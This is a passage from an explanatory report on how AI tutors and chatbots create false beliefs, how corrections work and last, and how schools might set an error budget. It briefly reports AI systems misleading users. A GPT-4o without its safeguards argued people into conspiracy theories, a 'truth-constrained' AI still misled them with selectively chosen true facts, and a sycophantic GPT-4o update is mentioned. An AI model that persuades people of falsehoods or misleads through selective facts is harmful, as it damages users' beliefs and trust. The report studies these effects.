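### AI corrections need an instruction to correct

Corbett and Tangen instructed their AI to correct a specific false belief. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) tested a chatbot without such an instruction. The chatbot, based on GPT-4o, discussed common misconceptions about money, such as the belief that past performance reliably predicts future returns. Participants rated their beliefs from −100 to 100.

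In the first of three studies, belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in a neutral statement that participants had discussed in the same way. Participants moved towards a neutral view of the misconception rather than disagreeing with it. The reduction was still present ten days later among those who returned.

In the second study, a chatbot instructed to correct people reduced their belief by about 49 points more than an unrelated task did. This figure is probably too high. The researchers removed people who wrote too few relevant messages, but only from the correction group, which lost 24% of its members while the other groups lost 5% or less. The people who remained in the correction group were probably more engaged.

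A chatbot told only to discuss the belief had no average effect, but 27.6% of the people who talked to it became noticeably more convinced of the misconception, compared with 10.8% of those who did the unrelated task. GPT-4o's inconsistent answers help explain this. When Ross and colleagues asked it about the same misconceptions several times, it sometimes agreed with the misconceptions and sometimes disagreed. Newer models may be more consistent, but a student who raises a false belief in an ordinary conversation can't count on a correction.

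The level of the explanation also affected how well a correction worked. In the third study, corrections matched to a person's knowledge of finance reduced belief by 54 points, while corrections pitched well below it had about half that effect. People found the simpler arguments less convincing and the chatbot less competent. Arguments above their level worked about as well as matched ones, perhaps because they sounded more expert.

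People also judge a correction by its source. In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed 543 Chinese adults a false claim that pregnant women should avoid the flu vaccine, followed by a correction. People believed the correction more when it was attributed to China's National Health Commission than to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. They were also more persuaded when the message acknowledged common worries before answering them. Students may therefore believe a teacher's correction more than the same words from the AI tutor that made the mistake.

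### Correcting false beliefs that an AI created

These studies dealt with beliefs people already held. Two other research groups first used AI to mislead people and then tried to correct the resulting false beliefs.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans for four experiments. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, 1,092 people used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Their belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100 when the AI argued for it, and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it.

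Everyone who had heard the case for the theory then received a correction. They read that the AI might have invented its evidence and confirmed that they understood this. A fresh copy of GPT-4o, given the whole earlier conversation, rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the AI argued for the theory. One participant was 49% sure at first that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, 99% sure after an AI had argued for it, and 10% sure after the correction.

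After the correction, belief fell below its starting point, but that is not the best comparison for judging whether the correction undid the harm. People began undecided about theories that were nearly all false, so a good argument against a theory would have lowered their belief even if no AI had misled them. Those who heard only the case against it ended 12.1 points below their starting point, about six points lower than people whom the AI had misled and then corrected. In the second experiment, which used ordinary GPT-4o, the difference was nearly ten points. The two groups had different conversations, so these gaps are not a clean measure of continued influence, but the misinformation could still have had a considerable effect after the correction.

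The measure may also miss some of the influence. Participants rated how sure they were that the theory was true, which is much like asking students directly what caused the fire. Nobody tested whether participants still used the AI's invented evidence when reasoning about something else.

Refuting false statements may also not be enough to remove a false belief. In the third experiment, the AI was instructed to use only accurate arguments, but it still raised belief by 4.6 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory, partly by selecting true but misleading facts. A teacher who checks a tutor's messages sentence by sentence could miss this kind of error.

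Correction worked less well in Spearing and colleagues' experiments with written text. Their two experiments, with 1,223 participants in all, used ChatGPT articles that made a misleading case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. In the first experiment, neither ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes nor a longer warning about AI's weaknesses significantly reduced the article's influence, though the longer warning did lower people's trust in AI generally. Perhaps readers became suspicious but didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the article, the same difficulty novices have with a tutor.

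In the second experiment, some people read a 77-word correction after the article. It said that much of the evidence was incorrect and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations but did not remove it. When people read both the warning and the correction, their answers did not differ reliably from those of people who had never read the misleading article. The correction did not address each argument, so a fuller one might have worked better. The questions were partly about opinions on tax, which may respond to correction differently from beliefs about statistics.

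The experiments with AI are more encouraging than the warehouse fire study because they offered far better corrections. All of Costello's participants were corrected within minutes by an AI that had access to every false claim they had heard. They had also been undecided a few minutes earlier, so they had little time to build on what the AI had told them. These results are good evidence that people can give up a false belief that came from an AI, but little evidence of how often they do, since a student who doesn't notice an error may get a vague correction months later or none at all.

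### Whether the corrections lasted

Several studies checked people's beliefs again some time after an AI correction. Corbett and Tangen followed people for two months, and Ross and colleagues for ten days. In a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, AI conversations reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which corrections of false claims about raw milk held for at least a week. In all of these studies, people already held the beliefs before the AI conversation.

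The tests of correcting false beliefs that an AI created ended too soon to show whether the correction lasts. Costello and colleagues last measured belief right after the corrective conversation, and Spearing's participants answered their questions after a one-minute word puzzle. No published experiment appears to have corrected a belief that came from an AI's mistake and then tested it weeks later. The closest comparison is the fake-news study mentioned earlier, in which some false memories survived the correction, but those memories did not come from an AI.

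A month-long study could have helped fill this gap for news stories. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake and discuss them with an AI that tried to correct their mistakes. Later sessions repeated two items from the previous session, but the researchers excluded these from their analysis because they wanted to measure how well people judged new items. On new items, accuracy without the AI was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start, even though the conversations improved people's judgements by an average of 21% while the AI was helping. Corrections from an AI may therefore remove particular errors without making people better at spotting new ones.

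## Who finds the error, and what correction costs

The researchers in these experiments could correct people because they already knew what was false and who had read it. Outside an experiment, someone has to discover the error, work out who received it, and get the correction to them. This works fairly well in classrooms for ordinary mistakes, but it mostly doesn't happen in private conversations with a chatbot.

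### Teachers, textbooks and scientific papers

When a teacher makes a mistake at the board, the whole class sees it. A pupil may object, or the same odd answer may turn up in a dozen exercise books. The teacher knows who was in the room and can correct the mistake with most of them within days. But someone has to know the right answer to notice the mistake, and nobody in Blackburn's geography class knew it.

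A textbook has far more readers, some of them specialists, so somebody is more likely to notice a mistake. The publisher can post errata and correct the next edition, but it seldom knows who bought the old one, and last year's students have no reason to check the errata. Readers can also miss mistakes, as the psychology textbooks' errors about statistical significance suggest.

Science has a more formal procedure. A journal can retract a paper, or publicly withdraw it, and citation databases show which later papers cited it. Authors still cite retracted work. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reviewed retracted articles about microRNAs, small molecules that may help to diagnose disease. Of the 792 that other authors had cited, 621 (78%) were cited at least once after retraction, for a total of 6,327 citations. About 30% had more citations after retraction than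 before it, but that comparison can mislead because an article may have spent longer in print after its retraction. An earlier analysis, described in *Continued use of retracted papers*, compared equal periods before and after retraction for 250 articles and found that citations fell for 96% of them.

Some authors cite a retracted paper to warn readers about it. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* examined 881 works that cited Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper linking vaccination with autism. They appeared between the paper's partial retraction in 2004 and March 2019, and 56% mentioned a retraction. The share rose from 38% in 2005–2010 to 72% in 2011–2018, after the full retraction, so the news took years to spread even though the paper was notorious.

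Warnings also come late. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* reports that journals took five years on average to publish notices about a group of suspect clinical trials. Citations of these trials peaked 45 to 65 months after publication, with or without a notice, so the typical warning came at about the peak. Some readers never see a warning, since only 98 of the 120 articles sampled in *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* had a clear retraction label on at least one public version.

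Notifying the people affected doesn't guarantee a correction either. The Publication Plan's *retracted papers are we doing enough to put discredited research to rest* (2023) describes a team that emailed authors who had relied on retracted trials. Just over half replied, and 80% of those were unsure what to do or did not intend to amend their papers. Some said they had no time to redo the analysis.

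### A private conversation

Usually only the person who asked sees a wrong answer in a private chat, and Li's learners rarely reported errors even when they were paid to. A student who discovers the mistake months later may not remember that it came from a chatbot.

An AI company is better placed than a textbook publisher to notify people of an error, because it often has a record of the exact words and the account that received them. It could in principle write to everyone who got the wrong answer, but no AI company is widely known to have done this for ordinary wrong answers. Companies improve their models, but that changes only later answers. For example, withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update did not allow OpenAI to correct what the model had already told people.

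Researchers can get a similar notice from *RetractoBot*, a project of the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, which automatically emails them when a journal retracts a paper they have cited. RetractoBot can find these researchers because citations are public. An AI company would have to search private conversations, and it would miss any it had not kept, including deleted chats. It might also be unable to contact people who had used the chatbot without an account.

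The search would also have to find the same error in different wording, and even a good tool would wrongly flag some conversations. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a particular error, and the tool finds every case but also flags one in 1,000 of the conversations without it. For each person who needed the correction notice, about ten others would get it by mistake, and it might introduce them to the false idea.

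Privacy is a harder problem, because to find everyone who received a wrong answer about a medicine, a company would have to search people's questions about their health. A correction notice on a shared computer could then reveal what someone had asked. Schools are an easier case because an AI tutor covers a few subjects, the school knows its pupils, and a teacher can give the correction in person. A school that wants this option has to arrange for the tutor's logs before anything goes wrong.

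### Shared and scattered errors

A model gets some things wrong whenever they come up, so many users see much the same error. These shared errors can mislead thousands of people, but they are easier to find, and one fix can stop them. Other errors depend on chance or on how the user phrased the question. A scattered error may appear in only one conversation, and nobody else may ever see it.

In the Munich mock exam, GPT-4 wrote about 63 pieces of feedback per exercise. In one exercise it used the wrong table 34 times, and in another it misread the variable about children 30 times. A lecturer who read five random pieces from each exercise would have had at least a 95% chance of finding each of these mistakes, but only about an 8% chance of finding a mistake that GPT-4 made once.

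If each of 30 readers independently has a 15% chance of reporting an error, as Li's learners did, there is a 99% chance that at least one will report it. But readers who share a misconception will all miss the same error.

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) measured how many errors a model repeats when the prompt changes. The study gave 16 open models the same multiple-choice questions several times, varying details such as the order of the options. On medical questions, most of the larger models changed their answer to at least half of the questions, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. On questions about common myths, most errors stayed the same across prompts. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are probably out of date, but the contrast makes sense because a model that has learned a popular myth will repeat it, while one that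 is guessing will vary its answers.

In one example, two versions of Meta's Llama 3 wrongly chose tetracycline for a pregnant patient, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy. One version chose it repeatedly, while the other changed its answer when the options were reordered. An ordinary accuracy test would score the two mistakes the same.

Ganesh and colleagues also found that several automatic methods for detecting false answers mostly detect inconsistent ones. These methods look for signs of uncertainty, such as different answers to the same question. They can catch scattered errors that no person would ever find, but they tend to miss errors that the model repeats with confidence.

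Current chatbots' answers to the same question still vary a lot from one run to the next. In July 2026, *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 answers by sending 200 questions that called for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each from each of two countries. Two answers to the same request named a different first item 32% of the time. The study did not check whether answers were right, and several items may deserve first place, so this figure is not an error rate. But a teacher who types in a pupil's question may not see the answer the pupil saw, so investigating a complaint requires the saved text.

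*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found more stable answers to simpler questions. The charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and found a handful of clear inconsistencies. In one recurring error, several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

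### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Someone who doubts an answer may ask another chatbot, which helps only if the second makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

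*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure from a test of 15 models in October 2026. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, but the vote included several much weaker models, which would have lowered its accuracy anyway. Only five of the 305 questions were answered incorrectly by all 15 models, and at least one of those five depended on a document that the models did not have.

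A second chatbot can help a user notice an error. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 15 recent models 480 questions in mathematics, science and other subjects. The best model was wrong on 7.7% of them, and all 15 were wrong on 3.3%. At least one other model was right on more than half of the questions the best model got wrong. A user would not know which model was right, but the disagreement would be a reason to ask a teacher.

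Agreement is harder to interpret. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, use a standard approximation for how many independent opinions a group of models is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of models and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Nee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.285 among seven mostly older models, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of models would be equivalent to more than 3.5 independent ones. The correlation can be much higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors, while the usual range among people is 0.1 to 0.3. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

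### The cost of one correction

After an error is found, a teacher still has to find out what each pupil believes, since some will have ignored or forgotten the mistake and others will have built on it. A pupil who has one fact wrong may need only a one-sentence correction, while one who now thinks blood travels in a single loop needs a new explanation of the circulation. Corrected beliefs can return, so the teacher should check again later.

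The table compares two cases in a class of 30. In the first, the AI tutor gave every pupil the same wrong explanation of ordinal variables. In the second, it gave each pupil a different wrong explanation. All the times are assumptions, including the 30 seconds a teacher takes to check one message. Errors in the second case occur at LearnLM's minimum rate of 0.14%, so the teacher has to read about 714 messages to find each one.

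| Step | One error shared by 30 pupils | 30 different errors |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | 50 sampled messages: 25 minutes | About 21,400 messages: 179 hours |
| Diagnosing | Class quiz and marking: 15 minutes | 3 minutes per pupil: 1.5 hours |
| Teaching | Whole class: 10 minutes | 5 minutes per pupil: 2.5 hours |
| Checking later | Class quiz: 5 minutes | 2 minutes per pupil: 1 hour |
| Total teacher time | 55 minutes | 184 hours |

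Correcting the shared error also takes about 20 minutes of lesson time for everyone. The scattered errors would take far more time, nearly all of it spent finding them. At the pace Christodoulou assumed, the class would receive 21,400 messages in about three weeks, so a teacher would have to spend some 60 hours a week reading them. No school will do this, so the teacher will find only the errors that come up in homework or exams, and the rest will go uncorrected.

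A second AI model could read the messages before the teacher does. If it flagged 2% of them and caught most of the errors, the teacher would have about 430 messages to check, which would take less than four hours. But the checker will probably miss errors that it would have made itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marker counted wrong answers as right if both models had made the same mistake. It therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. It would be reasonable for AI to search the full logs for scattered errors while a teacher samples each topic for errors that both models make.

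### How an error outlives the conversation

A student may repeat an error to a friend or post it in revision notes. Even a perfect search of the company's logs would miss the friend, who never used the chatbot. If the notes are on the web, a chatbot with a search tool may later use them in an answer. Companies also train new models on text from the web, which may include the notes. Someone who checks the claim may then find several pages that agree, without knowing that they all come from one wrong answer.

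AI search tools already cite AI-written text. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment. About 16% of the sources these tools cited were AI-generated. Much of that text may be accurate, so the 16% figure does not measure how many sources were unreliable.

In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (October 2026) tested what happens to false claims when models read each other's articles. Liu took 12 facts, such as the city where NASA held a briefing, and made a false version of each. Four models then wrote short news articles over five rounds, with two writers per model for each fact. In every round, the writers received material with three times as many false accounts as true ones. From the third round on, one group also read the previous round's articles, while a comparison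 group got more outside material instead. The models wrote 768 articles in all.

In the last round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles by writers who read earlier articles, compared with 85 of 96 in the comparison group, a difference of 7.29 percentage points. However, the number of articles that endorsed the claim fell from 22 to 14, or by 8.33 points. The writers had become more cautious and often attributed the false version to other people, but they still repeated it in full. For example, an article that reports a disagreement about whether the briefing was in Houston or Washington gives the next writer both the right city and the wrong one.

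The rise is weak evidence of a general effect. Six of the seven extra articles came from one model, Kimi. Liu also supplied so much false material that nearly nine out of ten comparison articles already contained the false claim. AI models did the main scoring, though a second one found changes in the same directions. The false claims were planted, whereas a real chatbot error might start on a single web page among many correct ones.

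Liu also tried removing the false detail from earlier articles, for example by replacing "Houston" with a vague reference to a location. This made almost no difference to the next articles, because the writers could still get the detail from the outside material. Correcting one web page may likewise do little while copies of the error remain elsewhere.

Chatbots can keep giving users a wrong answer after a fact-checker has published a correction. Full Fact (2026) recorded 39 major errors in five months of asking chatbots about fake images and false claims. It found six mistakes after publishing its own articles on the subjects, and five of them continued earlier errors. Two versions of Gemini still described a fake picture of the Earth from the Artemis II mission as real, and xAI's Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. These examples don't show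 how often this happens, and many of the errors probably came from misjudging a picture rather than from reading AI-written text.

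## Estimating the number of lasting false beliefs

If a pupil uses an AI tutor in every maths lesson for a school year, Christodoulou's guess of 50 messages a lesson gives 8,750 messages. At LearnLM's minimum error rate of 0.14% per message, the pupil would meet about 12 errors. How many of those become lasting false beliefs depends on a and p, for which the evidence is much weaker.

The best available figure for the adoption share comes from the statistics chatbot with planted errors. Stevens News gives ranges for participants' accuracy on the practice problems, with midpoints of 27.5% for people who met an error and 63% for people who did not. Suppose that everyone who adopted an error got the problem wrong, and that everyone else did as well as the people who never met one. Accuracy among those who met an error would then be 63% × (1 − a), so:

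a = 1 − 27.5/63 ≈ 0.56

The ends of the two ranges would give values from 0.50 to 0.62. At 0.56, the 12 errors leave the pupil with about seven false beliefs immediately afterwards.

The 27.5% is an average over everyone who met an error, including those who spotted it and solved the problem anyway. Learners in the study by Li and colleagues had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, but taking another 15% off for this would count noticing twice.

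No study gives a value for p, so this estimate takes the first day of the next school year as the later date and assumes that the pupil still holds between a tenth and a half of the false beliefs on that day. This gives 0.7 to 3.4 lasting false beliefs per pupil per year.

In the table, "measured" means researchers counted the quantity in AI tutoring of school maths, "borrowed" means they measured something similar in another setting, and "assumed" means the number is a guess.

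| Input | Value | Status | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, n | 8,750 messages | Assumed | Christodoulou's guess of 50 messages a lesson |
| Error rate, ε | 0.14% of messages | Measured, as a minimum | *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* |
| Adoption share, a | 0.56 | Borrowed | Accuracy figures in Stevens News |
| Persistence share, p | 0.1 to 0.5 | Assumed | No study |

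These figures are averages. If false beliefs arise independently, an average of 0.7 means that about half of pupils start the next year with no false beliefs from the tutor. At an average of 3.4, only about one pupil in 30 would have none.

### How far each input could be wrong

The exposure of 8,750 messages is probably too high for most pupils. In a trial in Sierra Leone, maths classes used Google's Gemini chatbot in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, reports more than 113,000 interactions. The trial had 1,763 pupils, but this number includes the comparison classes, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). If half of the pupils used Gemini, each had about 128 interactions, or 16 a week. At that rate, a pupil would have about 560 in a 35-week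 year, close to the 500 messages that the pace of the Eedi trial implies.

The Sierra Leone figure could be too high, because the interactions may include the pupils' own messages, or too low, because pupils seem to have worked in pairs and each may have read more than 128. The pupils' use was also unusually heavy. Ghahramani writes that 69% of them met their usage targets, compared with about 5% for voluntary educational technology.

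University students also send far fewer than 50 messages a lesson. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analysed 500 conversations from four courses and found an average of 25 messages per conversation. If the AI wrote half of them, Christodoulou's pupil would need four such conversations in every lesson to send 50 messages.

The error rate is more likely too low than too high. The tutors' corrections kept mistakes from accumulating, and LearnLM had instructions to ask short questions, keep to one line where possible and never give the answer. A chatbot that writes three paragraphs of explanation makes many more claims per message, any of which can be wrong.

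*Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026) reports much worse error rates. Children worked on tasks in Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks, while Gemini watched the screen and talked to them. In 48 of 1,170 classroom turns (4.1%), Gemini diagnosed an error that did not exist. For example, it told one child to use a "change x by" block when the child was already using it. Another 555 turns involved a real mistake, and Gemini missed it in 371 of them, or about two-thirds. In a small earlier pilot, it missed 8 out of 45.

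The rate of invented errors alone is about 30 times LearnLM's. Using 4.1% in the formula would give about 200 adopted false beliefs a year, which is not believable. A child looking at the right block can see the advice is wrong, so an adoption share of 0.56 does not fit these errors.

The same problem affects the main estimate, which combines LearnLM's errors with an adoption share from Li's study. Li designed each planted error to concern the topic participants were learning, which the practice problems then tested. Of LearnLM's five errors, only the one about the highest common factor seemed likely to leave a false belief about maths. If one error in five is misleading in this way, the pupil meets 2.4 such errors a year instead of 12. The estimate then falls to between 0.14 and 0.7 lasting false beliefs, the same result as lowering a from 0.56 to 0.11.

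Accuracy on practice problems is also a poor measure of belief. Some learners may have got a problem wrong because they were confused and gave up, not because they believed the error, which would make 0.56 too high. If instead everyone who failed to report an error believed it, *a* would be 0.85.

The chatbot's design also matters. In their 2026 follow-up, Li and colleagues found that learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty.

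### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time. The others stay at 8,750 messages, 0.14%, 0.56 and a persistence share of 0.3, which together give 2.1 lasting false beliefs. The upper limit for the error rate is 1%, the low end of the estimated rate of convincing errors in the Munich mock exam. It represents a general chatbot with no teacher checking it.

| Input changed | Range | Lasting false beliefs per pupil | Highest divided by lowest |
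|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, n | 500 to 8,750 | 0.1 to 2.1 | 17.5 |
| Error rate, ε | 0.045% to 1% | 0.7 to 15 | 22 |
| Adoption share, a | 0.1 to 0.85 | 0.4 to 3.1 | 8.5 |
| Persistence share, p | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.7 to 3.4 | 5 |

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, doubling any one of them doubles the result. The last column therefore shows only how uncertain each input is. With these ranges, the error rate and the exposure add the most uncertainty to the result, and a school could measure both from its own tutor's logs.

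Persistence (p) comes last only because its range is a guess. If p could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.8, it would matter more than any other input in the table. It is also the only input that can't be measured from logs, because measuring it requires testing the pupils again later.

Setting every input to its lowest value gives one lasting false belief for every 440 pupils, and setting every input to its highest gives 37 per pupil. Both extremes are unlikely. Pupils would probably grow wary of a tutor that made a convincing mistake every other lesson, which would limit *a*. A fair guess is that a heavy user of a tutor as accurate as LearnLM would form at most a few lasting false beliefs a year. For pupils who send 500 messages a year, the same calculation gives 0.04 to 0.2 each, so most would form none.

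### A hundred thousand pupils

If 100,000 pupils used an AI tutor as heavily as Christodoulou's pupils did, together they would start the next school year with between 70,000 and 340,000 lasting false beliefs from it. AI tutoring may soon reach that many pupils. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reports on the British government's plans to introduce AI tutoring tools in schools.

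The total for 100,000 pupils is large only because it is the estimate for one pupil multiplied by 100,000, and it is no more certain than that estimate. Chance has a smaller relative effect on the total. A pupil expected to hold two false beliefs could easily hold none or five, but across 100,000 pupils, chance would move the total by less than 1% if the errors were independent. The uncertainty about p would remain, so the highest estimate would still be five times the lowest.

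Scale changes how the false beliefs are distributed. A total of 200,000 could be 200,000 different mistakes, or ten mistakes each shared by 20,000 pupils. Pupils who share a mistake will confirm one another's error, though shared errors are easier to find and correct. Rare disasters also become likely, because something that happens to one pupil in 10,000 will happen to about ten among 100,000.

### Beliefs that the tutor corrects

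In the LearnLM trial, pupils resolved 95.4% of their misconceptions with LearnLM and 86.8% with a written hint. The estimated difference is about 8.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 6 to 11. Over the 467 LearnLM sessions in the analysis, that is about 40 misconceptions that pupils would have kept if they had been given hints instead.

LearnLM wrote its 3,617 drafts for roughly these sessions, about eight per session. If pupils had read the five faulty drafts uncorrected and a were 0.56, they would have picked up about three false beliefs. On these figures, the tutor corrects about 14 misconceptions for each false belief it creates. A pupil who read 500 messages in a year would, on average, have five or six misconceptions corrected and pick up 0.4 false beliefs. The tutor would create as many false beliefs as it corrected if its error rate were about 2% per message.

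The ratio probably doesn't hold for very heavy use. At eight messages a session, 8,750 messages would be just under 1,100 sessions and would produce about 93 extra corrections, but few pupils have that many misconceptions to resolve in one year of maths. The benefits will shrink as fewer misconceptions remain, while each further message still carries a risk of error.

The comparison with hints may also overstate LearnLM's benefit. Pupils could cancel a tutoring session before the first message arrived, and the researchers counted these sessions as hints. Pupils who cancel may be in a hurry or fed up with maths, which would lower the success rate for hints. The adjustment for earlier performance would not fully remove this bias. The human tutors also changed about a quarter of LearnLM's drafts, so some of the 8.5 points are due to their edits.

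Compared with human tutors, however, LearnLM resolved misconceptions only 0.4 percentage points more often, with an interval from −2.5 to +3.3. That is about two extra corrections in 467 sessions, which would not outweigh three false beliefs. Human tutors make mistakes too, but nobody counted theirs, so this comparison can't show which kind of tutor leaves pupils with fewer false beliefs overall.

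### The same delay for both sides

The 40 corrections were measured minutes after the help, when pupils answered follow-up questions that often included the question they had just discussed. It would be unfair to compare these corrections with false beliefs that have had until the next school year to fade. With p between 0.1 and 0.5, that comparison would raise the ratio from 14 to 1 to between 28 to 1 and 140 to 1, without any improvement in the tutoring.

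Corrections fade as well. In Corbett and Tangen's experiment on psychology myths, the gap between people whom the AI had corrected and people who had discussed something else fell from 33 points to 18 in two months. If corrections and false beliefs fade at the same rate, the ratio of corrections to false beliefs stays at 14 to 1. If half of the false beliefs last but only a tenth of the corrections do, it drops to about 3 to 1. The tutor would still do better than hints, but only if its error rate stayed close to LearnLM's.

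To compare net effects fairly, researchers would randomly assign pupils either to the tutor, with the level of supervision the school intends to provide, or to whatever they would otherwise use. Each pupil would stay in one group throughout. Months later, researchers would give both groups the same test, covering the misconceptions pupils started with and the mistakes in the tutor's logs. They would also have to count mistakes in the comparison group's hints, textbooks or human teaching.

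An ordinary test at the end of a trial partly measures the effect of lasting false beliefs, because they lower scores just as corrections raise them. For its 2026 trial, Eedi Labs planned to keep each pupil in one group for a term and give a standardised maths test before and after. But the supervising tutors will again have removed most of the errors whose effects the test might have shown.

Trials of less closely supervised AI have had mixed results. In Sierra Leone, pupils in classes that used Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations more in maths than pupils in the comparison classes. Using Gemini with a teacher in the room therefore did more good than harm on average, despite any false beliefs it caused. Pupils who were already strong in maths gained the most. Weaker pupils, who are probably also the least able to spot an error, had less benefit to offset the harm from errors.

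*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* also describes a trial with no clear benefit. At the University of Nottingham, 572 students had a 15-minute lesson in Esperanto and about 20 minutes of practice, with or without ChatGPT. On a test without AI, students who had used ChatGPT did no better than those who had not. If students learn nothing extra from a chatbot, even a few false beliefs from it leave them worse off.

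Evidence of this kind is growing quickly. The Stanford AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 papers on the causal effects of AI in education in November, up from 20 in March, though it still calls the evidence sparse. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies to investigate how AI affects how* announces three trials in England for 2027, including one that will test 13- and 14-year-olds' learning in biology with and without AI, and their retention about three weeks later. Three weeks is well short of a school year, and the announcement does not mention tracking the AI's mistakes, but researchers who kept the chat logs could add that.

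### An adult with occasional questions

Adults who ask a chatbot about health or voting typically have much lower exposure. If we assume that someone asks 20 health questions a year and that 5% of the answers contain an error, that person meets one error a year. With the borrowed adoption share of 0.56 and the same range for p, this gives 0.06 to 0.28 lasting false beliefs a year, compared with 0.7 to 3.4 for the heavy-use pupil.

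The total is a poor measure of harm because the formula counts every false belief equally. A pupil who is wrong about highest common factors will probably lose a mark, but an adult who wrongly believes it is safe to add a cold remedy containing paracetamol to a full dose of paracetamol tablets may take too much every winter. The adult also has no homework or exams to reveal the mistake, so p may be higher, although they might learn of it from a pharmacist or a leaflet.

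In the October 2026 test of seven chatbots, 13.9% of answers about voting contained errors. At that rate, a voter who asks five questions would encounter an average of 0.7 errors and form 0.04 to 0.2 lasting false beliefs. But a false belief about a registration deadline can do harm if it lasts only until the deadline. Serious errors of this kind appeared in 5.9% of answers, or about 0.3 per five questions. With an adoption share of 0.56, that would produce about one false belief for every six voters.

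That figure is probably too high, since people can check a date more easily than an explanation of statistics, and some will see the right date on a poster or in the mail. It still shows that p matters little when a single action does the damage, because a voter who misses this election has lost that vote, even though they may have forgotten the wrong date by the next one.

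## Setting an acceptable error rate

A school can also first decide how many lasting false beliefs per pupil it would accept, then use the formula to find the highest error rate that stays within that limit. Engineers who run large websites limit failures in a similar way and call the permitted amount an error budget.

### Where the error budget comes from

Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company keeps its online services running, describes how product managers set a target, such as answering 99.999% of requests successfully in a quarter. The other 0.001% is the error budget. A fault that makes 0.0002% of the quarter's requests fail uses a fifth of it. Developers can release new versions as long as some budget remains. If it runs out, the team pauses releases and works on reliability.

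The budget settles a recurring argument between developers, who want to release quickly, and reliability engineers, who want fewer changes. It also reflects Google's view that near-perfect reliability is rarely worth the expense. An improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the previous one, and people whose phones work 99% of the time can't tell whether a service is 99.99% or 99.999% reliable.

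*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is written for an online game. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks and the target is for 99.9% to succeed, the budget is 1,000 errors. A team that exceeds it must halt all changes except urgent and security fixes. This makes sense because changes cause roughly 70% of the outages.

Halting releases would help much less with an AI tutor, because an unchanged model keeps making mistakes at about the same rate. A school that had used up its error budget would have to change how pupils use the tutor, for example by having a teacher approve every message on the topic where the tutor performs worst.

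AI errors are also harder to count. Google's monitoring system can record a failed request automatically, but it would record a wrong explanation of ordinal variables as a success because the response arrived promptly and in full. Someone who knows statistics has to read the explanation to find the error.

The most important difference is that an outage ends when the game comes back, and old failures soon drop out of the four-week window. But a pupil who picks up a false belief in October may still hold it in June, along with others picked up since. A school therefore needs to limit how many false beliefs pupils still hold at a later date, and use that limit to work out how many errors to permit.

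### Working back to an error rate

If B is the number of lasting false beliefs per pupil that the school accepts, then:

highest acceptable error rate = B / (n × a × p)

Suppose the school accepts one lasting false belief per ten pupils a year, so B is 0.1. For a heavy user who reads 8,750 messages, with the earlier values of 0.56 for the adoption share and 0.3 for the persistence share:

ε = 0.1 / (8,750 × 0.56 × 0.3) = 0.1 / 1,470 = 1 / 14,700

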